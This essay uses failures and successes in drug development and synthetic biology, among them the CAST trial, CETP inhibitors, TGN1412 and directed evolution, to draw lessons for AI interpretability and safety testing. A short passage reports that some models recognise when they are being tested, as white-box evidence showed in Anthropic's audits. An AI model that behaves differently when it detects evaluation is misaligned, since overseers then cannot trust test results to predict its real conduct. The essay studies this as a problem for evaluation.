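A complete map may not be enough to supply missing knowledge. In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published a complete map, called a connectome, of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. They had traced the connections by hand through thousands of electron microscope images.

Forty years later, the diagram is still not enough to predict what the worm will do. It shows which neurons are connected, but not how strong the connections are, and it doesn't always show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. In 2023, researchers at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The signals often differed from what the researchers expected from the anatomy, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they are not wired to. In 2024, a Chinese team simulated a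 worm's brain and body, and the simulated worm zigzagged towards food much as a real one does, but the team had to fit the strengths of the connections to recordings of living worms.

Simulations of the fruit fly have been more successful in some ways, although its brain is far larger. In 2024, researchers published a connectome, or wiring diagram, of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. One team simulated every neuron as the same simple unit and activated the ones that taste sugar. The simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Another team modelled the part of the brain that sees motion. They estimated the unknown connection strengths by training the network to detect movement, and the model then matched recordings from many earlier experiments. So a wiring diagram can reveal a lot about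 a reflex or an early stage of vision. Neither model covers learning or hunger, which change how the same wiring behaves.

The human genome is a similar case. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* reports that biologists had read nearly all of its 3 billion letters by 2003 and found that barely 2% of them are genes. Much of the rest helps control when genes are active, through hundreds of thousands of stretches like the one Casgevy cuts. Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist at Edinburgh, finds it "embarrassing" that nobody yet knows where all of them are or which genes they control. Casgevy's developers needed to understand only one of these stretches very well, and the full sequence helped them find it.

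A model's weights are a more complete map than any of these, since they include the strength of every connection. Anyone who runs them can also reproduce the model's behaviour almost exactly. Worm biologists have wanted a simulation like this for 40 years, but even a perfect one would only bring them to where interpretability researchers start. They could see what the worm does in any situation they tried, but would still need an explanation to predict what it does in others.

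## Why designs based on known mechanisms failed

Some of the best-documented failures in medicine involve drugs that had exactly the intended effect on the molecule or heartbeat they targeted. They are well documented because researchers tested the drugs in large randomised trials, where they counted deaths and heart attacks whatever the researchers expected. Synthetic biologists, who build new gene circuits into living cells, have documented similar failures.

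Five causes explain most of these failures. A *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters, may not track that outcome. A design may have side effects that nobody looked for; other parts of the system may compensate for the change; a part that works in one context may fail in another; and the animals or cells used in tests may differ too much from the target. Many failures had more than one cause, and better description would have prevented some failures much more easily than others.

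### Drugs that suppressed the wrong heartbeats

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats that start in the ventricles, the main pumping chambers. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes why doctors once thought a drug that suppresses these beats would save lives. The extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping.

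The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the researchers first gave patients a drug openly and randomised only those who responded to it. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (8.3% against 3.5%). Arrhythmias, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo.

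A much smaller trial in 1980 had already shown signs of the danger. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes the trial, which compared a similar drug, lorcainide, with a placebo in 95 people who had probably just had a heart attack. By the sixth week, nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with one of the 47 on the placebo. Among the surviving patients with week-six heart recordings, severe arrhythmias affected only two of 24 on the drug and 13 of 34 on the placebo. The researchers called lorcainide an effective anti-arrhythmic agent. The results did not appear until 1993, too late to inform CAST.

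Nobody has established why the CAST drugs killed people. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, discuss one likely explanation, called re-entry, in which an electrical signal circles through the heart and keeps setting it off. The length of tissue that cannot yet respond to a new signal is

$$\lambda = v \times r,$$

where $v$ is the signal's speed and $r$ is the time the tissue takes to recover. A signal can keep circling only if $\lambda$ is shorter than the loop. Suppose a scar creates a loop of 10 cm. With a speed of 50 cm per second and a recovery time of 0.25 seconds, $\lambda$ is 12.5 cm and the signal dies out. If a drug slows the signal to 30 cm per second, $\lambda$ falls to 7.5 cm and the signal can circle indefinitely. The drugs in CAST did slow the signal, so they could have suppressed the extra beats while making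 it easier for one of the remaining beats to kill.

If this account is right, a drug that lengthens the recovery time without changing the speed should work better. Researchers tried one, d-sotalol, in similar patients and stopped the trial early because 5.0% of those taking it had died, compared with 3.1% on placebo. Lane and Tinker note that doctors in this trial used doses that made the heart's recovery dangerously slow, which can trigger a different arrhythmia, and that no modern trial would allow this. Better description would therefore probably have prevented the second failure, or at least made it less deadly. But it came only after researchers had acted on a plausible explanation of CAST and again seen more deaths on the drug than on placebo.

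Philosophers of medicine often cite CAST to show that doctors should trust statistical evidence over mechanistic evidence. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* reports Holman's reply that the case is an example of massive bias from drug companies' money and does not settle the question. Whether or not he is right, doctors discovered the danger by counting deaths, which required no theory of arrhythmia. Holman's point also matters for AI, because the companies that would rely on interpretability in a safety case pay for much of the research.

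Interpretability researchers also use surrogate endpoints, such as a probe's score or the activity of a feature linked to deception. If a developer suppresses the feature and the probe's score falls, that is like suppressing the extra heartbeats. The developer still has to find out whether the model deceives people less.

### Good cholesterol and a sticky particle

People with more HDL, often called good cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. In 1990, researchers in Japan described people who had unusually high HDL and lacked CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that blocking CETP protected rabbits from clogged arteries. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib, which blocks CETP, was therefore supported by a known mechanism, human genetics and animal experiments.

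Torcetrapib worked as intended on cholesterol. In a trial with 15,067 patients, all of whom took a statin, it raised HDL by about 72% and lowered LDL, the harmful kind, by about 25%. But 93 patients on torcetrapib died, compared with 59 who took only the statin. The researchers stopped the trial in December 2006.

Three other companies' drugs were a fairer test of the idea. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) compares all four drugs. The last two columns of the table give the share of patients who had a major event, such as a heart attack.

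| Drug | Patients | Change in HDL | Events on drug | Events on comparison treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +70% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | +27% | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +132% | 12.9% | 12.8% |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | +104% | 10.8% | 11.8% |

The prediction from HDL failed most clearly for evacetrapib. In observational studies, people with 15 mg/dl more HDL had about 22% less heart disease. Evacetrapib raised HDL by about 60 mg/dl, four times as much, which would correspond to a reduction of $1 - 0.78^4$, or about 63%, but it did not reduce heart disease at all. Anacetrapib helped a little, but Armitage and colleagues can explain all of its benefit by the fall in harmful cholesterol. Merck did not seek approval for anacetrapib, which accumulates in body fat.

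The drugs also distorted a measurement that doctors relied on. Laboratories usually estimate LDL, in mg/dl, with the formula

$$\text{LDL} = \text{total cholesterol} - \text{HDL} - \frac{\text{triglycerides}}{5}.$$

The last term represents the cholesterol in another kind of particle and is based on a fixed ratio between that particle's fat and its cholesterol. Blocking CETP changes this ratio, so the formula underestimates LDL. Another routine test had a similar problem with anacetrapib, showing a 41% fall in LDL where a more careful method showed 17%. A probe could mislead researchers in the same way if they trained it on a model and kept using it after changing the model.

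Better description would probably have prevented the HDL failures. Later genetic studies found that variants of the CETP gene lower the risk of heart disease only when they also lower a protein found on harmful cholesterol particles. People inherit gene variants more or less at random, so comparing people with different variants is something like a randomized trial. If researchers had done these studies first, they would have had good reason to doubt that raising HDL would help.

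In November 2026 Novartis's drug pelacarsen failed even though it had passed that kind of check. It reduces how much lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), the body makes. Lp(a) is a cholesterol-carrying particle whose level depends mostly on genes, and the genetic evidence that it causes heart disease is strong. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the drug lowered Lp(a) by 78% in a trial with more than 8,300 patients in 42 countries, but did not delay heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Roughly 12% of patients in each group had one, according to CP24's *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors* (2026). Steven Nissen, who led the trial, said people had "uniformly expected" a good result.

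The cardiologist Kausik Ray still thinks Lp(a) causes heart disease. In an interview, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026), he suggests that Lp(a) might make existing deposits in the arteries less stable without adding to them. The drug might therefore work only in patients whose other risks are poorly controlled, only at higher levels of Lp(a), or only after longer treatment.

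Each of these is possible, but before seeing the result, nobody predicted which patients would fail to benefit. People with a protective gene have low Lp(a) from birth, while the patients in the trial had low Lp(a) for about five years, after decades of damage. Intervening on a cause of a disease does not always help once the disease is established. To prevent this failure, researchers would have needed to describe what Lp(a) does at each stage of the disease, which is far more than showing that it is a cause.

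### Side effects away from the target

The poor link between HDL and heart disease explains why torcetrapib did not help, but not why it killed people. The drug raised blood pressure by about 5 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Armitage and colleagues think the higher blood pressure probably outweighed any benefit. The drug also raised blood pressure in rats, which do not make CETP, so this effect must have come from something other than blocking CETP.

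Other evidence makes blood pressure a less satisfying explanation. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects cannot fully explain the failure. It assumes that lower LDL should have cut deaths by 25% and higher HDL by 75%, so a side effect would have had to add about 125% to hide both benefits and still leave patients worse off. The 75% seems much too high. Applying the observational link to torcetrapib's rise in HDL gives about 43%, and Armitage and colleagues would expect a short trial to show perhaps half of any such benefit. The three later drugs are better evidence. They affected blood pressure far less and did not repeat the harm, but they brought little or no benefit either. Torcetrapib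 therefore probably failed both because its side effects were harmful and because its intended mechanism brought little or no benefit.

Researchers could not have found the side effect by studying CETP further, because the effect did not involve CETP. They would have had to find out what else the drug acted on, which could have been any other molecule in the body.

In Alzheimer's disease, plaques of amyloid, a protein fragment, build up in the brain. An enzyme called BACE1 makes the first of two cuts that release amyloid. In 2012, researchers in Iceland reported that a rare mutation that makes this cut less likely protects people from the disease. Merck's drug verubecestat blocked BACE1 and lowered amyloid in the spinal fluid by more than 60%. But in a trial of 1,958 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's, those who took the drug declined as fast as those who took a placebo. The drug also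 had side effects, which probably came from blocking BACE1 itself.

One explanation was that the treatment came too late, so Merck also tried it in 1,454 people with earlier symptoms. After two years, patients on the higher dose had worsened by 2.02 points on a scale of dementia severity, compared with 1.58 on placebo. Other companies' BACE inhibitors also failed, and some showed signs of harming memory and thinking. All the large trials had stopped by the end of 2019.

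Amyloid plays some part in the disease, since lecanemab, an antibody that clears it, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months in a trial that reported in 2022. Blocking BACE1 causes trouble because the enzyme also cuts dozens of other proteins, including some that neurons need to maintain their connections. Biologists had identified several of these proteins before the large trials began. As with the *lac* operon, they knew the parts and connections but not the quantities, in this case how much of the enzyme a patient could do without.

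Developers can catch most common side effects of a change to an AI model by testing the model on unrelated tasks. They would miss harm that appears only in situations the tests don't cover, as people studying cholesterol missed torcetrapib's harmful effects.

### When other parts compensate

Biological systems often compensate for a missing part, which can weaken a treatment or mislead researchers. Ray gives an example from current research on blood fats. The proteins ANGPTL3 and ANGPTL4 have overlapping effects, so if a drug blocks one, the other partly compensates. He now favours targeting a complex of ANGPTL3 and a third protein because blocking it might shut the pathway down more completely. Lane and Tinker describe something similar in heart cells, where several electrical currents help the cell recover after each beat. If a drug weakens one current, the others can compensate up to a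 point, so the drug may look safe until a patient takes a second drug.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares an experiment on songbirds with one on language models. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once. If researchers destroy the region instead, the song deteriorates but then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also upsets the circuits that normally receive signals from the region. Someone who did only the silencing experiment would think the region was necessary for singing.

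For language models, they cite work by Rushing and Nanda from 2024. Removing an attention head often does less damage than the head's own contribution would suggest, because self-repair by later parts of the model makes up some of the difference. If a head adds $D$ to the score of the correct next word, and removing it lowers the score by only $\Delta$, the share repaired is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\Delta}{D}.$$

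If a head adds 2 points but removing it lowers the total by only 0.8, then $R = 60\%$. Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of repair varied a lot between texts and that the repair sometimes overcorrected.

Some of this repair is an arithmetic effect of rescaling. Just before choosing a word, the model rescales its activity to a standard size. If removing a head makes the activity 10% smaller, the rescaling makes everything that remains about 11% larger than it would have been. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this could repair up to 30% of a head's direct effect. They traced some of the rest to small groups of neurons that normally offset part of the head's effect and do so less when the head is removed.

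A quick experiment overstates the importance of the silenced region in the finch, because the bird needs time to recover. It understates the importance of the head in the language model, which compensates immediately, with no change to its weights. Further training could add a slower kind of recovery, closer to the finch's.

Hu and colleagues want researchers to say in advance what a part does and predict which other parts will change when it is removed. This is much easier in a model than in a bird. Better description therefore seems more useful against compensation than against most side effects, but researchers have to describe the altered system as well as the intact one.

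Biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute tried to build a cell with as few genes as possible. They started from a bacterium with a synthetic genome of 901 genes and designed a smaller one, using what biologists knew about each gene and some experiments that disrupted genes one at a time. The cell did not live. One reason was that some genes had looked unnecessary because another gene did the same job, and the design had removed both.

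After more thorough experiments and three rounds of building and testing, the team had a living cell with 473 genes in 2016. They did not know what 149 of those genes did, nearly a third of the total. Later work cut the number of unexplained genes to about 90. The cells also divided into odd shapes and sizes until researchers restored 19 of the missing genes. Seven of those 19 were necessary for normal division, and the function of most of the seven was unknown. The team found a set of genes sufficient for life only by testing which cells lived.

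### Gene circuits that depend on their surroundings

Synthetic biology began with two circuits in *E. coli* that looked very much like engineering. Both appeared in *Nature* in January 2000. Timothy Gardner, Charles Cantor and James Collins built a *toggle switch* from two genes whose proteins repress each other. If $u$ and $v$ are the amounts of the two proteins, a simple version of their model is

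$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{\alpha}{1 + v^2} - u, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{\alpha}{1 + u^2} - v,$$

where $\alpha$ is how fast the cell makes each protein when nothing represses it. The exponent of 2 means that the repressors work cooperatively, so doubling a large amount of repressor cuts production to about a quarter. With $\alpha = 10$, the equations have two stable states, one with $u \approx 9.9$ and $v \approx 0.1$ and the other with the values swapped. With an exponent of 1, there is only one stable state and no switch. The model therefore told the researchers what kind of parts to look for, and five of their six versions worked. A brief dose of a chemical or heat flipped the switch, and it stayed flipped.

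Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler put three repressors in a ring so that each blocked the next. Their model predicted that the proteins would rise and fall in turn. The circuit, which they called the *repressilator*, did oscillate, but visibly in only about 40% of the cells, and the timing varied from cell to cell.

Ten years later, progress had been slower than many people hoped. In *Five hard truths for synthetic biology*, a 2010 *Nature* news feature, Roberta Kwok reported that many of the field's standard parts had never been properly measured. Even well-measured parts could behave unpredictably when engineers combined them or put them into a different kind of cell. Circuits quickly became unmanageable as they grew, some parts interfered with the host cell, and random variation between cells could make a circuit fail even if it worked on average.

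Much of the failure came from interactions between the circuit and its host cell. A gene circuit uses the cell's own machinery for making proteins, so a demanding circuit slows the cell's growth, and slower growth changes how quickly proteins build up. The equations for the toggle switch leave out these effects. An electronic component also draws power, but it usually doesn't change the speed of every other component on the chip.

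Better description has helped with this more than with any other cause of failure. In 2016, a group at Harvard found several sources of the repressilator's irregularity that they could remove. The gene added to make cells glow, so that researchers could watch the oscillations, was interfering with the circuit. One of the repressors worked at such low numbers that a difference of a few molecules had a large effect. After the group made its changes, the oscillations were so regular that whole flasks of cells stayed in step without signaling to each other.

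The same year, researchers in Boston published Cello, a program that turns a written description of a logical function into a DNA sequence. It chooses from a set of gates, each made from a repressor. The researchers had measured each gate's response in one strain of *E. coli* under fixed conditions. Cello matches each gate's output to the next gate's input range, and stretches of DNA between the gates reduce interference. Of 60 circuits, 45 worked correctly for every combination of inputs, and 92% of the output states across all the circuits were correct.

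These two figures suggest that the failures were concentrated in a minority of circuits. Most circuits had three inputs and therefore eight output states. If each state had an independent 92% chance of being right, only about half of such circuits ($0.92^8 \approx 0.51$) would be completely correct, compared with the 75% that were. Bad interactions between two parts usually spoiled several states at once, and measuring the parts separately had not revealed these interactions.

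In 2026, engineers can design a small logic circuit for a well-measured bacterium with a good chance that it will work the first time. Researchers have extended Cello to yeast and a common gut bacterium, but they had to build and measure a new set of gates for each. For anything less familiar, engineers still build and test many versions. A team led from Rice University measured more than 100,000 versions of a circuit in human cells in one experiment and used the results to train a model that predicts how other versions will behave. New parts are harder still, as Gray and colleagues found with their repressors. Designs have become more reliable mainly because engineers measure parts in the conditions where they will be used and stay within those conditions.

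Context also limits what people can learn from a failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied the CAST result too broadly, to patients with many other heart conditions, although the trial included only people who had had a heart attack. If an edit damaged one AI model, researchers would need to be just as cautious about assuming that it would damage others.

### Tests on the wrong animal

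On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody for autoimmune disease and leukaemia. It activated T cells, which direct much of the immune response, through a receptor called CD28. This was expected to calm an overactive immune system because in rats such antibodies mainly multiplied the T cells that restrain the others. The company, TeGenero, had also tested TGN1412 in monkeys, choosing a species in which the relevant part of CD28 is the same as in humans. The monkeys tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the men received one five-hundredth of that dose.

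Within about 90 minutes, all six began to react. Their T cells released large amounts of inflammatory signals, and their organs started to fail. All survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

In 2010, British researchers found a likely reason. Humans have many memory T cells, which respond quickly and strongly to an infection the body has met before. These cells carry CD28 in humans but had lost it in the monkeys. The company had checked that CD28 was the same in both species, but not that the same cells carried it.

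A slightly better description of the monkeys' immune cells would have prevented this disaster. Measuring CD28 on their memory cells would have been enough, though nobody had a particular reason to do it. A better test would also have prevented it. Standard tests on human blood cells had shown no danger, but when researchers later fixed the antibody to a surface before adding the cells, the cells released the same inflammatory signals.

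AI developers seem better off than TeGenero because they can test the model they plan to release instead of relying on an animal substitute, but test conditions may still differ from real use. Tests are usually shorter and tidier, and they rarely give a model the same opportunities to do harm. Some models also recognise tests, a problem with no counterpart in TeGenero's monkey studies. When white-box evidence shows that a model recognised a test, as it did in Anthropic's audits, the developer learns only that the test was a poor guide and still has to find out what the model would do in real use.

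## Where design worked without full understanding

Torcetrapib and verubecestat failed even though researchers knew a lot about the molecules they blocked. But doctors prescribe useful drugs that nobody could explain when regulators approved them, and manufacturers use improved enzymes although chemists often can't say why the improvements work. So design does not always require a known mechanism. In these cases people had a good way to tell which candidates worked, so they had much less need for an explanation.

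### Drugs that researchers found by their effects

Drug companies have two main ways to look for new drugs. In *phenotypic screening*, they test many compounds for a desired effect on cells or animals without first choosing a molecular target. In *target-based* discovery, they start with a molecule, usually a protein, that they believe drives the disease, and look for a compound that acts on it. Many companies switched to target-based discovery after gene cloning became practical in the mid-1980s.

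In 2011, David Swinney and Jason Anthony traced how the new drugs that American regulators approved from 1999 to 2008 were discovered. Fifty of the small-molecule drugs (ordinary chemicals, as opposed to antibodies and other large biological molecules) were first in class, meaning they worked in a new way. Phenotypic screening produced 28 of these and target-based discovery only 17, although the industry had concentrated on targets. Among drugs that followed an earlier one of the same class, 83 came from target-based discovery and 30 from phenotypic screening. Choosing a target seems to have helped most after someone had shown that acting on it benefited patients.

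The Italian lecture slides *Come vengono scoperti i nuovi farmaci?* reproduce Swinney and Anthony's list, which gives the mechanism as "unknown" for nine of the 28 drugs, including ones for epilepsy and angina. In *Phenotypic Drug Discovery*, Vincent, Nueda and colleagues (2022) describe the better-known case of lenalidomide, a blood cancer drug that chemists developed from thalidomide after seeing what thalidomide did in patients. Several years after lenalidomide was approved, biologists found that it makes the cell's own disposal system destroy certain proteins. Chemists are now trying to design other drugs that work this way.

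In 2014, Jörg Eder and two colleagues at Novartis extended the count to 2013 and seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They classified 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs as target-based and attributed only eight to phenotypic screening.

Much of the difference comes from definitions. Eder's team counted 33 biological drugs, such as antibodies, as target-based, while Swinney and Anthony had kept these separate. The team also reserved "phenotypic screening" for tests of large numbers of mostly random compounds. It put another 25 drugs in a new category because chemists had started from a substance with known effects. One was varenicline, a stop-smoking drug derived from a plant compound known since 1912 to act like nicotine. Swinney and Anthony had counted it as phenotypic.

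The line between phenotypic and target-based drug discovery can be hard to draw. Researchers found ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, by its effect on cells, but they had chosen those cells because they carried the gene for the faulty channel. Vincent and colleagues call the drug a phenotypic success, but it is not among the eight phenotypic successes that Eder counts.

Definitions explain only part of the difference. If we leave out the biological drugs and recombine Eder's two groups without a target, target-based discovery still leads by 45 to 32. The longer period matters because drugs in this sample took a median of 22 years from the first publication of the idea to approval. Of the 33 drugs that began without a target, 29 originated before 1985, so the first count probably came too early to judge target-based discovery.

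We can't tell from either count which method is more likely to succeed, because both leave out the projects that failed. But both show that people can find a drug without knowing its target, and Eder's team found that the mechanism was unclear or unknown for about a quarter of such drugs. Regulators could approve them because clinical trials had measured what happened to patients.

### Design by selection

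Arnold (2018), in *Innovation by Evolution*, recalls that protein engineers in the 1980s did not know enough to design useful enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. She thought this was still true in 2018, when she shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for *directed evolution*, her method for producing useful enzymes without that knowledge. Researchers make random changes to an enzyme's gene, test the resulting enzymes, keep the best and repeat.

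Her first major success was getting subtilisin E, an enzyme that cuts up other proteins, to work in a solvent that normally disables it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Directed Evolution of Enzymes and Binding Proteins* (2018) describes the test. Bacteria made the mutated enzymes, and the researchers put these on plates containing the solvent and a milk protein. An enzyme that still worked digested the protein and left a visible halo. The researchers took the gene for any enzyme that left a larger halo than its parent and mutated it again. After four rounds they had an enzyme 256 times as active as the original in 60% solvent, an average gain of fourfold per round.

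Arnold had to move in small steps because she could test only a few thousand enzymes at a time. Subtilisin E has 275 amino acids, and each could change to any of 19 others. That gives

$$275 \times 19 = 5{,}225$$

enzymes with one change, but about 13.6 million with two. She could search the first group fairly well and only a tiny part of the second, so she relied on small gains that multiplied over several rounds. This works only if a path of working enzymes leads from the starting point to the goal. The biologist John Maynard Smith had argued in 1970 that natural evolution needs such paths too.

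Nobody had predicted the mutations that helped, and Arnold could not explain them. She says the process does not require people to understand an enzyme's structure, how it folds or how it works. The Academy says more cautiously that, because no laboratory can vary every position at once, researchers must use what they know about the molecule to choose which ones to vary, and then add some randomness.

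They also need a starting enzyme that already does the job a little. Arnold's laboratory found some of its best ones through chemistry. In 2012, two of its members noticed that a reactive form of one family of enzymes resembled a substance chemists use to build rings of three carbon atoms. They mixed the enzymes with suitable ingredients, found weak activity and improved it by evolution. The laboratory later evolved an enzyme that joins carbon to silicon, which no known natural enzyme does. It worked 40 times as well as the starting protein.

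Arnold's basic rule is "You get what you screen for." As a result, according to the Academy, researchers who select for one property may lose another, even an unrelated one. By testing for both heat stability and activity at lower temperatures, one team made an enzyme stable at temperatures 14°C higher without losing that activity.

### Proteins designed from scratch

Protein designers had a theory long before they had a reliable method. Around 1960, Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme with chemicals and found that it regained its shape and activity when he removed them. He concluded that a protein's sequence of amino acids determines its shape. If $s$ is the sequence, $x$ a possible shape and $G$ the free energy, the protein settles into

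$$x^* = \arg\min_x G(x; s),$$

the shape with the lowest free energy under normal conditions.

This principle defines the right shape but gives no practical way to find it. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have about $5 \times 10^{47}$ possible shapes. Trying ten trillion a second would take around $10^{27}$ years, yet many proteins fold in seconds or less. Biologists still can't work out in detail how most proteins fold.

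In 2003, a team led by David Baker at the University of Washington designed Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a shape that nobody had seen in nature. Their program alternated between choosing a sequence to suit the shape and adjusting the shape to suit the sequence, using an approximate formula for the energy. The real protein matched the design to within about the width of an atom. The team had designed only the final shape, not how the chain would fold into it, and later experiments showed that it folds in a more complicated way than small natural proteins usually do.

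AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, replaced most of the explicit physics with a neural network trained on the protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. The program also compares related proteins from many species, because amino acids that touch each other tend to change together during evolution. In the 2020 blind tests, its predictions were often about as accurate as experiments. The blog Nintil points out that nobody solved the problem by discovering simple laws that determine a protein's shape. Data and computing power were enough for most purposes. AlphaFold predicts the final shape well but reveals little about how the protein folds. Researchers therefore reached the second level of understanding, prediction, for the shape while their description of the folding process was still incomplete.

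Design soon followed with RFdiffusion, which Baker's laboratory published in 2023. It was trained to remove random noise from protein structures, so it can start from pure noise and produce a new structure. A second network then proposes a sequence for that structure, and AlphaFold 2 predicts whether that sequence will fold as intended. In tests on five target proteins, about 19% of the designs attached to their target. With the laboratory's earlier method, which was based on energy calculations, researchers often had to test tens of thousands of designs per target. If each design independently has a 19% chance of attaching, testing 20 designs gives a 98.5% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.81^{20}$).

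In practice, designs for the same target do not succeed or fail independently. In 2025, the startup Chai Discovery reported testing up to 20 antibodies designed by its Chai-2 system against each of 52 targets. About 16% of the antibodies attached to their targets. If successes were independent, testing 20 designs per target at that rate would give at least one working antibody for about 97% of targets, but the company found one for only half. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, and a designer cannot tell from the average success rate which ones are hard.

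BindCraft, another design program, had success rates between 10% and 100% in 2025, depending on the target. In *AI After Drug Development*, Mahajan calls it transformative for proteins that biologists have studied well. He concedes that it may do worse on unfamiliar proteins and those without a fixed shape, and that its results may sometimes be no better than those from phage display. In that older method, researchers screen huge numbers of variants on the surface of viruses.

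Enzymes are harder to design than proteins that only bind to a target, because they must also speed up a reaction. In 2025, a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel designed enzymes for a standard test reaction, and the best was about 100 times as efficient as earlier computer designs. The team then changed an amino acid that previous designers had considered essential, and efficiency rose roughly another tenfold. Measuring the altered enzyme showed the team that the earlier account of how these enzymes had to work was wrong.

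Better protein design has so far done less for medicine than these results might suggest. Mahajan says that drug companies rarely lack ideas for molecules and that the expensive part is testing them in people. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, instead thinks the main difficulty is choosing the right target. Her team spent more than five years finding the target for an inherited kidney disease. AlphaFold then helped them design a compound for it unusually quickly. The compound worked in human cells and mice and is on its way to clinical trials.

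### What partial knowledge of a mechanism adds

Evidence from human genetics can help with the choice of target. If people with a variant of some gene get a disease more often, the gene probably plays some part in it. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, examined 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease. They defined relative success as

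$$RS = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{genetic support})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{no genetic support})},$$

where success means getting from the first human trials to the market. The ratio was 2.6. It rose to 3.7 for evidence from diseases that a fault in a single gene causes, probably in part because researchers can be more confident that they have the right gene.

Drug programmes with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it, but most still fail. If 10% of all programmes succeed and 5% have genetic support, which is close to the share among current trials, the success rate is about 24% with support and 9% without it. Pelacarsen, which lowered Lp(a) without preventing heart attacks, had strong genetic support.

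In most cases, the genetic evidence also came after the drug programme had begun. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* gives the example of two established classes of diabetes drug whose targets later turned up in genetic studies. The ratio therefore mostly shows that targets with genetic support were better, but it doesn't measure how much companies would gain by using genetics to choose targets. Companies that did start from genetics took an average of 21 years to get from the discovery to an approved drug.

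Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, repeated the analysis with their own software and got 2.72, compared with the original 2.63. One carefully curated public database gave a similar result. But when they pooled trial data from several public sources, the ratio fell to about 1.5. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because a much larger share of the pooled pairs count as successes, which compresses the ratio. Partial knowledge clearly helps, but the size of the benefit depends a good deal on how people record success.

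Genetic evidence also helps much more in choosing among promising candidates than in finding a drug from nothing. By 2020, large genetic studies had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes. Of those without evidence from a single-gene disease, only one was the target of a marketed diabetes drug. Of the 19 genes with that stronger evidence, four were targets of marketed drugs.

### Why these successes needed a good test

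The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Nintil quotes, explains why people can sometimes design things without an explanation of how they work. When a new clock design took months or years to build and test, clockmakers needed a detailed theory to judge which designs were worth trying. If trying a design takes almost no time or effort and people can recognise an improvement, they can search much more widely with much less theory.

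The test has to be trustworthy as well as cheap. Nintil quotes Jack Scannell and colleagues, who compared two ways of looking for antibacterial drugs. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in infected animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested about ten million compounds against chosen bacterial proteins but had less success.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that the true quality of each candidate and its test score both follow a bell curve, with correlation $\rho$ between them. If researchers test $N$ candidates and keep the one with the best score, its expected quality is

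$$\rho \, m_N$$

standard deviations above average, where $m_N$ is the expected highest value in $N$ random draws. For 300 candidates $m_N$ is about 2.9, and for ten million it is about 5.3. A test with a correlation of 0.8 and 300 candidates gives 2.3, while a test with a correlation of 0.4 and ten million candidates gives only 2.1. The extra candidates do not make up for the worse test.

Arnold's halo was a good test because it measured nearly what she wanted, an enzyme that worked in the solvent. Protein designers can also directly measure whether a design attaches to its target. Drug developers have a harder time because their cheap tests use cells or animals, while their trustworthy tests use patients. This causes Mahajan's bottleneck. *The value of translational biomarkers to phenotypic assays* argues that many successful drug searches measured something that earlier research had already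 linked to patients' health. These researchers used much of their knowledge of the disease to design the test, without specifying in advance how the drug should work.

Training an AI model makes many small changes towards a better score, so it is much closer to directed evolution than to rational design, although training calculates which changes should help, while Arnold had to try them at random. Developers also get what they screen for, so it matters a great deal which behaviour they can test.

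Some tasks have excellent tests. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. A mathematician can use such a proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it, as long as the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. The checker also tests every new proof, so nobody has to assume that the model will keep behaving as it did during training, as developers must when they test a model only before release.

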